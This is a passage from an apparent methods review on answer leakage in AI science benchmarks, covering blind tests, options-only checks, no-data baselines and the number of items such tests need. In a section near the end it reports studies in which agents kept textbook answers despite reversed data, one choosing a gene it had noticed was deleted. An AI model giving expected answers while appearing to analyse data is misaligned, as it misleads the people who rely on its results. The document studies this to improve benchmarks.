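In most leakage checks, the benchmark's builder withholds material that a model should need to answer a question, then sees whether it finds the answer anyway. The result depends on what the builder withheld, so a benchmark can pass one check and still leak badly in another way.

### The protocol without the data

A methods section can reveal results because researchers usually finish writing it after they have seen the results. Suppose the methods section of the invented sepsis paper describes a test of how much of the drug's effect on mortality comes from better kidney function. Researchers seldom try to explain an effect they didn't find, so a model can infer that the drug affected mortality, and probably reduced it, even though the description contains no results.

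The best evidence on text written with hindsight comes from tests of diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) examine benchmarks in which a model diagnoses a patient from a written case description. Benchmark builders often take these descriptions from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao tested four language models on several versions of 1,053 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, asking them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

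The models were right 25.4% of the time when the text contained only the patient's earlier medical history and what staff recorded on arrival. They were right 39.7% of the time with a summary of the kind benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. A filter had already removed any benchmark-style summary that stated the diagnosis. These gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because a doctor could have learned some of the extra information by talking to the patient on arrival, and MIMIC-IV has no doctors' notes from then.

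Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms from every version, but the gap between the summaries and the arrival records did not shrink. It was 14.2 percentage points before the deletion and 14.8 after. Other words carried the same information, such as "melena", the black stools that point to bleeding in the gut. Replacing the terms with a placeholder was worse than leaving them in, as it raised the accuracy of a simple text classifier from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because a placeholder shows where the text named a diagnosis. Deleting the terms did not have this effect.

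A description of a patient is supposed to contain clues to the diagnosis, so these figures don't apply to methods sections. But people similarly remove or mask suspicious text in RWE-bench's protocols. If a sentence still makes sense without the sensitive part, deleting that part is probably safer than masking it.

Li and colleagues also had a model try to fill in RWE-bench's blanks from the protocol alone, and they did this twice. If both attempts used the same text, the second one mainly helps with leaks that the model exploits only some of the time. If it exploits a leak with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in two independent attempts is:

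> 1 − (1 − p)²

If a model has probability p of finding a leak on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of two attempts finds it is 75% for p = 0.5 and 19% for p = 0.1. If the model cannot detect the connection, p is 0 and more attempts will not help. If people corrected the protocol between the two attempts, the second shows only whether the corrections worked against that model.

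Filling in blanks is also a poor way to find leaks in a methods section, because most of those leaks reveal the direction of a result and not its size. A model that infers from the protocol that mortality fell still can't produce the masked value of 0.75. Someone who compares its answer with the paper's might conclude that the protocol leaks nothing, even though the benchmark requires only the right direction and significance. The check can also wrongly suggest a leak. If the masked sentence still contains the words "increased survival", the model can get the direction right without the protocol.

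A better check is to ask the gate question with and without the protocol, and to attribute any difference in accuracy to the protocol. Some of that difference might not come from leakage, since a protocol also explains what the question means. But reviewers could use large differences to decide which protocols to reread.

### The options without the question

An options-only test finds items whose answer options give away the key. In an unusual version of this test, *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for checking multiple-choice benchmarks, gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options. Each model chooses one and guesses the missing question. A majority vote decides whether the models solved the item, and a judge model compares the guessed question with the real one. The toolkit flags an item only if the models solved it and the guessed question doesn't match.

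The second condition exempts items whose question the models can infer from the answer choices. For example, a model might pick "soda can" from a list that also has Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. The item is flawed if the model picks the can because it is the only drink, but the toolkit accepts the item if the model infers that the question is about recycling.

To validate this check, a researcher compared guessed and real questions for 271 items. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with the researcher on 82% of them, while a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. This suggests that GPT-5 is fairly good at recognising a matching question, but an item that passes may still be unsafe with other models.

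The second condition is a mistake for a benchmark of data analysis, because a model that infers the question and answers it from medical knowledge still hasn't analyzed the data. A builder of such a benchmark should flag every item that models solve from the options alone, whether or not they infer the question.

Flagging every solved item makes luck a bigger problem. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

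> 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16

About one in six good items would fail through lucky guesses. Repeating the test with the options in different orders reduces this, because a model that is guessing will rarely choose the right answer every time.

No version of the test can detect a leak in the stem. For example, "By how much did the drug reduce mortality?" reveals that the drug reduced mortality, but the question passes if its options are four neutral numbers.

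### The question without its scientific context

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds custom science benchmarks from about two million existing question-and-answer pairs. A language model writes wrong answers to turn the selected pairs into multiple-choice questions. To check these wrong answers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 all the options and a simplified question, without the supporting scientific context. It scored 22%, close to guessing.

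This result is better evidence that the options don't leak than that the full items don't, because simplifying the stems may have removed the words that give away the answer. If the original stem mentions "the protective effect of albumin" and the simplified one mentions only albumin, the item passes the test even though its original stem reveals the answer. A blind test should use the stem exactly as it appears in the benchmark.

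Claude Opus 4.6 also rated 500 items from 1 to 10. The average was 8.7 for how well the distractors resisted elimination by superficial cues, and 7.9 for their scientific plausibility. These averages can hide a minority of very bad items. For example, the average would still be 8.7 if 86% of the items scored 10 and the rest scored 1. A rating is also weaker evidence than a blind score, because the judge has to detect a cue and identify it as one, whereas a model taking a blind test only has to use it.

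### How many items does a blind test need?

A blind score close to 25% could be chance or a small leak, and telling them apart takes more items than many benchmarks have. Suppose a builder wants to distinguish a true blind accuracy of 30% from the 25% expected by guessing among four options. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm (hence the 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting the leak (hence the 0.842), the number of items needed is:

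> n = [(1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.30 × 0.70)) / (0.30 − 0.25)]² ≈ 610

If some items leak completely and models can only guess on the rest, a score of 30%, five percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, means that one item in fifteen leaks.

RWE-bench has 366 gate questions. Even if all had four options, a test on the full set would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a leak of this size. The real chance is lower because outcomes for questions about the same paper are correlated. With an average of m questions per paper and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 2.3 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the factor is 1.65 and the builder needs about 1,000 questions.

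With 50 items, the test has an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if the true blind accuracy is about 43% or higher. If *SciCustom*'s 22% blind accuracy comes from the same 500 items as the ratings, its 95% margin of error is about 3.6 points. That would rule out a blind accuracy of 30% on the simplified questions, at least for Claude Opus 4.6.

Running the same items many times makes each item's score more precise, but estimating how often the builder's method produces leaking items requires more items.

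### The source paper without the cited evidence

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can follow citations. An agent starts from one computer science paper and has to find the answer to a question in one or two others, which it reaches through the reference lists. A question leaks if the starting paper contains enough to answer it.

The builders tested 1,651 candidate items on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-chat, first giving the models only the question, the options and the starting paper. They dropped 68 items (4%) because the models, apparently at least two of the three, could identify the correct answer from these alone. They kept items that only one model could solve, and labelled them "Silver" if all three models chose the correct answer when also given the cited paper.

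The check removed only 4% of items, although pure guessing would have removed about 16%. The distractors probably explain the difference. For each item, GPT-5.4 had tried to answer the question from the starting paper alone, and its wrong answer became one of the options. A model with only that paper will tend to choose that option. This is a clever way to write distractors, but it means that the low rate of shortcuts partly reflects how attractive that option was.

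In another check, the models also received the cited papers. The builders dropped 434 items (26%) because the models still did not converge on the answer key. In some of these, a distractor was also correct. This check finds unreliable keys, not leaks, and it removed more than six times as many items as the leakage check. A builder who only tests whether questions are too easy would keep all of these faulty items.

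The two checks can also work against each other. Requiring models to agree on the key favours items whose key stands out when the models have the evidence, and such a key may also stand out without it. Leading commercial models answered between 49% and 73% of the released items with no papers or tools, which Park and colleagues attribute to familiarity with the literature. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had served as a filter, but an item it could solve still passed if the other two filter models could not solve it.

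A version of this check for medical benchmarks would give the model the protocol text, any supplementary files and everything else in the task except the database. This would test the material together, as the agent receives it.

### The evidence without the proposed answer

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) made 194 questions from papers on Arctic science. To check each question, they gave one model the question, its context and the relevant passages, but not the proposed answer. That model worked out its own answer and any plausible alternatives, and a separate model compared these with the proposed answer. The second model also checked that the evidence supported the proposed answer, that the question matched the finding's scope, and that the context didn't reveal the answer.

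The distractors go through a separate check. A model writes four to six candidates by changing a number, category, direction, scope or entity. Another model keeps a candidate only if specific evidence in the paper contradicts it under the conditions in the question. It rejects claims that the paper never mentions, which is useful for medical items because a distractor such as "fewer infections" may be true but unreported.

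Having a model reconstruct the answer from the evidence protects against wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions. It is almost no help in detecting leakage, because a model with the evidence should succeed whether or not the question gives the answer away. Only the instruction about context addresses leakage, and it relies on the checking model to notice the problem.

The distractor method may even introduce a cue. If every distractor is the key with one detail changed, the key resembles the other options more than they resemble each other. Suppose the key is "lower mortality within 28 days" and the distractors are "higher mortality within 28 days", "lower mortality within 90 days" and "lower infection rates within 28 days". Someone who picks the most common value for each detail will reconstruct the key.

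Wilcox and colleagues state that no expert reviewed the questions and that the remaining error rate is unknown. They label the items machine-accepted, which is more honest than calling them validated.

### Searching for suspicious phrases

A builder can also search the items for particular phrases without using a model. *SPARK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for a training dataset of 234,000 science problems generated from papers. Its filter discards any question that matches one of 21 text patterns, including "the authors", "according to the provided" and "the text states".

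These patterns detect questions that depend on a document the reader can't see, but not questions that reveal their answers. "By how much did the drug reduce 28-day mortality?" gives away that the drug reduced mortality, yet it matches none of the published examples. A neutral question that mentions "the study" would be removed.

A similar list for leakage would be easy to write. It could include "persisted", "remained significant", "was attenuated", "independent risk factor" and "P <", all of which can reveal a main result. Searching for these terms takes little effort and gives the same result every time, and outsiders can see exactly what the search covers. But it can't be enough on its own, as the "melena" example shows, because a model can use words that the list's author didn't think of. It is also best to have a person read the matches, since some are harmless, such as "persisted"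 in "symptoms that persisted for three days".

A language model can apply rules that are hard to express as patterns. *BenchMarker* uses one to check items against 19 rules from educational testing, including a rule that the question stem and answer options must fit together grammatically. On AI benchmarks, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 81% of these judgements. A checker that never reported a violation would have agreed on 74%, so the improvement is modest.

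The toolkit also searches the web for copies of each item, but it ignores pages that contain only the underlying knowledge, such as the paper an item was made from. An item could therefore pass this search even if its answer is the first sentence of a public abstract.

### Dropping what two models already answer

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026), a benchmark of single-cell biology, uses a more direct filter. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet try to answer every question without analysing the dataset, and the researchers discard a multiple-choice item if both models get it right. This checks for leaks in the stem and options together, as well as for answers that the models have memorised or can guess from knowledge of biology.

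Discarding a question only when both models answer it correctly protects good questions from being removed because of lucky guesses. With four options and one correct answer, two models guessing independently are both right only 6% of the time. But the rule also misses many leaking questions. If a hint gives each model a 70% chance of finding the correct answer, both succeed 49% of the time, so about half of the questions with such a hint remain.

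Discarding every item that either model answers correctly would remove 91% of the leaking items, but also 44% of the good ones. A builder could do better by asking each model every question ten times with shuffled options and discarding the items that either one solves far more often than chance.

For the benchmark's open-ended questions, a judge model scores the answers from 1 to 5, and the builders drop a question if both models score above 3. This threshold may be too high. The rubric for scoring agents gives full credit for a fact only if the answer ties it to evidence from the dataset, and an answer with no fully credited facts gets at most 2. If the builders used the same rubric for filtering, a model could state the correct finding from memory and still get at most 2, so the question would stay in the benchmark. For a leakage check, the judge should ignore the evidence and only compare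 the answer's conclusion with the paper's.

### What human reviewers were asked

Reviewers can find leaks that models miss, but most of these projects didn't ask them to look for leaks. Park and colleagues had seven graduate students from their research group review 1,078 items. The students checked whether the question was clear and answerable from the cited papers, whether the evidence supported the answer key, and whether the relevant sections were labeled correctly. They flagged 116 items, and the lead author removed 35. Six of those were trivial or poor questions, but leakage was not one of the students' criteria.

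Each item had only one reviewer, so agreement between reviewers can't be measured. The median review took 88 seconds. Reviewers saw an analysis of the item by GPT-5.4, the model that wrote the question. This saves time, but it may lead reviewers to accept the model's evaluation of its own question.

For *SciCustom*, three master's students judged whether 50 items were scientifically correct and relevant to the topic. The items scored an average of 0.92 for correctness and 0.70 for relevance, but Gu and colleagues give no figure for agreement between the students. Reviewers for *HEUREKABENCH* manually checked for invented content, duplicates and questions about findings the team had not reproduced. Of the three benchmarks, only RWE-bench had reviewers look for leaked results in the methods sections, and its paper also gives no figure for agreement.

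*SPARK* had the most careful human review. In each of ten disciplines, two paid experts assessed 30 items without seeing the original answers or labels. They agreed on 99.3% of judgements about whether a question contained all the information needed to answer it. Much of this agreement could be chance, because nearly all the questions did. Two people who each say yes at random 98% of the time would agree on about 96% of items. A review for leakage would have the same problem if leaks are rare, so it should report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, or include some items with deliberate leaks to see how many the reviewers find.

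Reviewers need a precise task, such as reading the question and options without the paper, choosing an answer, and underlining the words that led them to it. Two people should do this independently, without having seen the answer key, because it is hard to judge a hint fairly once you know the answer.

### Limits that the model checks share

A model may miss leaks in questions written by a model from its own family, since both can overlook the same cues. Evidence on this is limited. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions for *AgentHop* and also took the test, so Park and colleagues had a different model generate another 91 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% on these and 79.0% on its own. That suggests it gained no large advantage from writing the questions, but the 95% confidence interval for its score on the new questions runs from 69.7% to 86.2%, so an advantage of nine points remains possible. The experiment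 also measures how well GPT-5.4 answers its own questions, not how well it finds leaks in them. Using different companies' models for writing and checking is an easy precaution.

Removing the questions that a model answers correctly also leaves a set weighted toward its mistakes, which lowers its score. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored below chance on the filtered Ukrainian legal items. Keeping only questions on which models agree with the answer key tends to raise those models' scores instead. Models used for filtering should be left out of the main comparison, or at least marked with a note.

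A stronger model may use a hint that the checking model missed, as GPT-5.6 did on the same legal items. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are now well behind the best models, so items that passed their filter may no longer be safe. Builders would have to repeat the blind tests with each new generation of models and publish the results next to the ordinary scores.

None of these model checks tests whether one item gives hints about another. RWE-bench excludes additional results to try to prevent this kind of leak. Finding the leaks that remain requires testing items in pairs or having a person read all the items from a paper together.

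The table shows which routes each check can detect, provided the checking model or person can spot the leak. "Partly" means the check covers only some leaks of that kind or can't separate them from others.

| Check | Stem | Options | Other items | Protocol text | Training data | Web search during the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in the blanks from the protocol | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
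| Ask the gate question with and without the protocol | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Show only the options | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Show the options and a simplified question | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Show everything except the data or cited evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Reconstruct the answer from the evidence | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
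| Search for suspicious phrases | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Drop items that two models answer without data | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Search the web for copies of the item | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Have people read all items from a paper, with the protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

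## How much can a model answer from prior knowledge alone?

An item can be easy to guess even if its wording passes every check. The question "Among patients with sepsis, how was frailty associated with death in hospital?" is neutral, and its options can be too. But frail people are more likely to die of most things, so a model with some medical knowledge can choose "higher" without opening the database, and that answer will nearly always match the paper's result.

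A no-data baseline measures how far such guesses go. *BioStudyBench* has the most thorough one among benchmarks made from medical papers.

### Twenty-five tasks from new studies

To rule out memory as far as possible, Li, Karim and Gensbigler used only studies that came out after the tested models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. The latest cutoff that any developer reports is June 2026. They started with 404,019 PubMed records first made public between July and September 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance, including as a preprint, which ruled out 95 candidates.

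Automated filters cut the records to 2,131 studies that analyse existing data that outsiders can obtain and make a single claim that a program can score. Further screening, which relied partly on blind guesses by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, left 35. Two of these were excluded for scientific reasons and eight because their data were not accessible.

In 12 of the remaining 25 tasks, the agent must report the direction and significance of an association. In the other 13, it must report a number, such as the share of Brazilian workers who work at night. The agent gets a neutral question and the name of a public data source, but no files. It has to find and download the data, work out what the variables mean and run the analysis, within 90 minutes and 300 turns.

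Agents need the literature for variable definitions and the conventions of earlier studies, so the builders limited search by date instead of switching it off. The search tools request only records from before the cutoff, then check every date again because databases sometimes enter 1 January when they lack the exact date. The tools also remove links to later papers that cite a record and block the source paper. General web search is off, and the agent's code can reach only approved hosts. In 17,429 tool calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff.

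Each model attempted every task three times with data and tools, and three times with only the question and the answer format:

| Model | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 |
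| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

Data and tools raised scores by 47 percentage points on average, so most of these tasks seem to test analysis. On individual claims, a model with access to the data corrected 69% to 84% of the errors it had made without the data, and rarely changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

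GPT-6 Astra passed 50.7% of the tasks without data and 94.7% with data. Since data rarely overturned a correct guess, it could probably have passed roughly half of the tasks it passed with data by guessing (50.7 / 94.7 ≈ 54%). It may well have done the analysis on those tasks too, but its score doesn't show whether it did.

The baseline can also reveal differences between models that score the same with data. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both passed 94.7% of tasks with data, but Gemini had a lower baseline, so it gained more from the data. This difference could easily be chance, because with only 25 tasks, a baseline near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

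### Prediction without recall

In a much larger test, Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol only the neutral questions for all 2,131 shortlisted papers. The model had to predict the direction and significance of the result, give its best numerical guess and state whether it recognised the finding. It correctly predicted both direction and significance for 83% of the 1,673 non-null findings. Its numerical guess fell inside the paper's confidence interval for 52% of the 1,313 papers that allowed this comparison.

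Contamination probably explains little of this success. GPT-6 Sol labeled 85% of the findings as unfamiliar, yet it still matched 81% of the non-null findings in that group. A model's labels are weak evidence of what it has memorized, but the publication dates also suggest little contamination. If some results had reached the training data early, perhaps through a conference abstract, the model's guesses would likely be better for July papers than for September papers. Its match rate for non-null findings varied little, at 85% for July, 82% for August and 83% for September.

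A model can recall a finding only if it was trained on it, but it can predict a finding it has never seen if it was trained on enough similar ones. Choosing papers newer than the model prevents most recall but not prediction. A new paper's findings may also become easier to predict as models learn more medicine, even if none of them was trained on it.

Some data sources were more predictable than others. GPT-6 Sol matched 93% of non-null findings from CHARLS, a survey of older people in China, 90% from MIMIC and 87% from NHANES, a US health survey. Researchers have used these sources heavily, and many of the papers test variations on familiar associations. The rate was 62% for studies that mainly use genetic variants to investigate cause and effect, which differ in their choice of variants and outcome data.

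Part of the 83% may require no medical knowledge. If most of these papers report that the outcome increases with the exposure, a program that always answers "higher, significant" will also score well. Next to the no-data baseline, a benchmark builder should report the best score possible from giving the same answer to every question.

### Null findings are harder to guess

GPT-6 Sol matched only 16% of the 101 null findings. It predicted a significant effect for 61% of the papers with a null result and correctly predicted no significance for the other 39%. In more than half of that 39%, it presumably still predicted a direction, which did not count as a match.

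The instructions may have made this worse, because they told the model not to "hedge into 'null' merely because you are unsure". It also had little reason to bet on a null result. Only 6% of the findings in this comparison were null, so a model could do badly on them and still match most findings overall:

> 0.94 × 0.83 + 0.06 × 0.16 ≈ 0.79

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes that models overestimate success because they learned from a literature that favours positive results. It outlines a test on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials but doesn't run it. GPT-6 Sol's guesses are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with the model having correctly learned that published papers mostly report significant effects.

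Null items, where the correct answer is that the study found no association, protect well against guessing but are hard to score. One paper in *BioStudyBench* found no association between blood magnesium and depressive symptoms, with an odds ratio of 0.92 (0.83 to 1.03). GLM 5.3 calculated almost exactly these numbers and reported no significant association, but it entered the direction as "negative" in the answer form. *BioStudyBench* lists this as a failure.

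### Screening out easy guesses

Li, Karim and Gensbigler used the blind guesses as a "recall screen", although it can also flag results that the model predicted rather than remembered. GPT-6 Sol reviewed each shortlisted paper together with the earlier guess and rated the "recall risk" from 1 to 5. If the guess had matched the paper's direction and significance, the rating had to be at least 4 and the paper's verdict could be no better than "maybe". If the numerical guess also fell inside the confidence interval, the rating was 5. The rating was 1 or 2 if the guess was wrong, or if it predicted an effect where the paper found none.

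The builders also told the reviewing model to rate "textbook" pairs, such as frailty and mortality, at least 4 even if the guess was wrong. This is sensible because one wrong guess doesn't prove that a question is hard.

The screen still let through many tasks that models could pass without data, as the baselines of 24% to 51% show. It relied on guesses from one model, and other models may have different prior knowledge. Ovcharov found the same weakness when he filtered legal questions with a single model.

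Selecting against predictable findings also raises the risk that the benchmark's answers are wrong, because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a fluke or a mistake. When the published result is wrong, an agent that analyses the data correctly will disagree with the paper and be marked wrong. The builders reduced this risk by favouring findings with very small p-values, and null findings from large samples with narrow confidence intervals.

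### Does excluding secondary results leave easier questions?

*BioStudyBench* never uses a subgroup result as a paper's headline claim, and its builders told the reviewing model to reject papers whose headline claim was a subgroup result or an interaction. But the same instructions list null findings and "stratum-specific numeric estimands" (numbers for a single subgroup) among the results that are hardest to guess.

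These instructions conflict less than they seem to. Their example of a stratum-specific number is the prevalence of hepatitis C among men who have sex with men in NHANES (3.5%). The population is narrow, but this prevalence can be a paper's main result, and one of the 25 tasks asks for a closely related number. It is hard to guess because the question asks for an exact number. The direction of a drug's effect in patients over 65 is much easier to guess because it is usually the same as in younger patients.

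Significance is harder to guess in subgroups because more of their results are null, and GPT-6 Sol failed on null results. In RWE-bench's albumin example, a model with medical knowledge will easily guess that low albumin goes with higher mortality across all patients. It would probably miss the result for patients with cirrhosis, where neither association was clearly significant. The exclusion rule is meant to remove the harder subgroup question and keep the easier one about all patients.

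A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of primary and additional results, that 6% of the primary and 40% of the additional ones are null, and that a model guesses both kinds as well as GPT-6 Sol guessed headline claims. Its expected scores without data are:

> primary results: 0.94 × 0.83 + 0.06 × 0.16 ≈ 0.79
>
> additional results: 0.60 × 0.83 + 0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 0.56

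The average over all items is 68%, or 79% without the additional results. The 40% is invented, and the true figure could be lower in abstracts because authors have little room there for subgroups without a striking result. The evidence on subgroups is also weaker than the evidence on null findings. Li, Karim and Gensbigler measured how often GPT-6 Sol guessed null findings, but their view of stratum-specific numbers appears only in an instruction to the reviewing model.

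Excluding subgroup results is still justified, because a subgroup result and the main result would each help a model answer the other. But while exclusion can reduce leakage, it can also make the remaining questions easier to guess, which only a no-data baseline would show. Null primary results avoid this conflict because they are hard to guess and a benchmark builder can include them without adding a subgroup of a larger result.

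### Predictions in other fields

The best-known early demonstration is BrainBench, which Luo, Rechardt and colleagues introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each of its 200 main test cases pairs an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which the result is substantially altered. Models identified the original 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for human experts and 50% for guessing.

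Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none. For example, models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. They did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods to identify the more plausible result. The researchers calculated which version of the text was more predictable to each model, rather than asking it for an answer as a normal exam would.

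The results of economics papers are also partly predictable. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered study plans and asked them to forecast the size of each effect, including effects in subgroups. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers.

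Before forecasting, Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of the results and excluded papers that had any. The models reported recalling results for some of the excluded papers but for none of the remaining ones. Vivalt also removed the best-predicted papers step by step, in case some had leaked, and the models still beat the average-effect forecast on the rest.

Longer study descriptions tended to go with better forecasts, although the relationship varied between models and sources. Researchers normally write protocols before they have results, so a protocol should contain no hindsight. But if more detail helps a model predict the outcome, supplying a protocol will raise a benchmark's no-data baseline even without hindsight.

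Results in the natural sciences seem much harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Models were generally more accurate on multiple-choice questions than when they had to write an answer or give a number. The best of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but age is probably not the only reason for the difference from medicine, because physics experiments seldom have a standard answer like "higher risk, significant".

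### Taking the text away, then changing it

A study of cancer trials shows how accuracy falls as a model gets less of a paper. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, used the same 250 trials as Koechli and colleagues' earlier work on spin. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to decide whether each trial had met its primary end point. Their accuracy with different inputs was:

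| Input | Accuracy across the three models |
| --- | --- |
| Title and abstract | 0.96–0.97 |
| Title only | 0.79–0.88 |
| Identifier only | 0.63–0.67 |
| Abstract with the outcome reversed | 0.96–0.99 |
| Reversed abstract plus the original identifier | 0.95–0.99 |

The identifier is the paper's DOI, a string that publishers use to label an article. The models varied their answers, and Gemini classified 55% of the successful trials as positive but only 25% of the failed ones, so the DOI helped it tell them apart. Windisch and colleagues note that Gemini need not have remembered the trials, since a DOI can also reveal the journal and year. The DOI scores still look unimpressive, because 146 of the trials succeeded and always answering "positive" would have scored 0.58.

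The title scores matter more to benchmark builders, because a neutral question often contains much the same information as a title. Few titles stated the outcome outright, and the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 when they reversed the results in the text. The models must have recognised some trials or inferred the outcome from the treatment and the disease. The study can't distinguish recognition from inference, because the trials date from 2005 to 2023 and the models had probably seen many of them.

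For the last two tests, the researchers changed the abstracts so that successful trials appeared to have failed and vice versa. The models nearly always followed the changed text. Adding the original DOI made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's accuracy and lowered that of the other two models by about a point. Prior knowledge therefore matters most when the text doesn't contain the answer. If a protocol does state the result, a model will probably answer accordingly even when the result is surprising, so a leak can help with the items that are hard to guess.

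### When the data contradict what the model knows

Agents are less likely to change their answers when the evidence is in a dataset. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) took 18 questions about single-cell biology and edited the data files behind them. One version removed the evidence for the correct answer, and another reversed it so that the data supported a different option.

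Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the researchers reversed the evidence, only 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full credit.

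Zhang and Li also calculated a stricter score, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also reacts when the evidence is removed and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, which suggests that they weren't rejecting the data for contradicting established biology, as a scientist might reasonably do.

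Replacing the gene names with meaningless labels in ten of the questions shows how much prior knowledge contributed. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs in which they followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but often didn't rely on it when they recognised the genes.

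Access to the data added only 12 percentage points on these questions, compared with 47 on *BioStudyBench*, so a benchmark's choice of questions can matter more than the agents' skill. A no-data baseline shows how many questions a model could have guessed, but not which answers in a normal run came from the data.

### What this means for RWE-bench

RWE-bench has no such baseline, and findings in its subject area are unusually predictable. Of the 2,131 papers in the blind test, 186 used MIMIC, and GPT-6 Sol matched 90% of their non-null findings from the question alone. The *BioStudyBench* instructions list biomarker ratios and death in intensive care as a textbook pair. Reviewers who checked a sample of candidate studies by hand approved only one of 24 intensive care cohorts, partly because of this type of study and partly because many papers defined their patients vaguely. None of the final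 25 *BioStudyBench* tasks uses MIMIC.

The contamination that Li and colleagues concede is therefore only part of the problem, because a model could still predict the source papers' results if those papers were removed from its training data. The differences between models that they point to don't rule this out. The models tested on *BioStudyBench* scored between 24% and 51% without data, so a gap between two models can reflect what they know about medicine.

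The 90% suggests that a current model without the database could outscore the 2025 agents that had it. It is not directly comparable with the 71.2% of gate questions that RWE-bench's best agent answered correctly, because GPT-6 Sol is a newer model, the 90% leaves out null findings, and some gate questions combine several outcomes. A model that guessed each gate correctly with an independent probability of 80% would pass every gate in a task with the average 2.3 gates about 60% of the time (0.8^2.3). The masked sentences would then often give away the direction and significance of the remaining answers. By comparison, the best agent succeeded on 39.9% of tasks.

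This comparison also suggests that the agents of 2025 didn't guess much. An agent that reports the result of a faulty analysis can score lower than one that ignores the data and gives the textbook answer, so prior knowledge may not have inflated their scores much. Guessing becomes a bigger problem if a later agent learns to give the expected answer whenever its analysis produces a surprising one.

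## How else can primary and secondary results be kept apart?

Excluding additional results is the easiest way to stop one result from giving away another. The builder labels each result and deletes the additional ones, and nobody has to control the order of the questions. Even if someone downloads the benchmark and puts all of a paper's questions into one prompt, there is no subgroup result to reveal the main finding. Most of the alternatives only work if the person running the test follows the instructions.

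### What exclusion leaves untested

Researchers usually check whether a main result holds under other assumptions, and doctors want to know which patients it applies to. An agent can get full marks on RWE-bench without addressing either question. In the invented sepsis study, an agent that reports a risk ratio of 0.75 without noticing the distortion from early deaths would score the same as one that corrects for it and gets 0.81.

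This fits poorly with the benchmark's stated purpose. Li and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for scoring only final answers. They give the example of a study that finds a positive main association but also a similarly strong "effect" on a negative-control outcome, which the treatment can't plausibly affect. If patients who received the sepsis drug had also spent fewer days in hospital the year before, the two groups must have differed from the start, and the mortality result would be in doubt. But if an abstract reported such a check, the sorting model would probably label it "additional", and RWE-bench would drop it.

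Comparing subgroups is also a separate skill. A benchmark without subgroup items can't detect an agent that treats a significant effect in men and a non-significant one in women as proof that the effect differs by sex.

### One result per paper

A builder can keep only one item from each paper, so that no other item can reveal its answer. *BioStudyBench* does this with its headline claims. *SciPredict* is similar, in that experts chose recent papers and wrote a prediction question from each, but Sehwag and colleagues don't state a strict limit of one question per paper.

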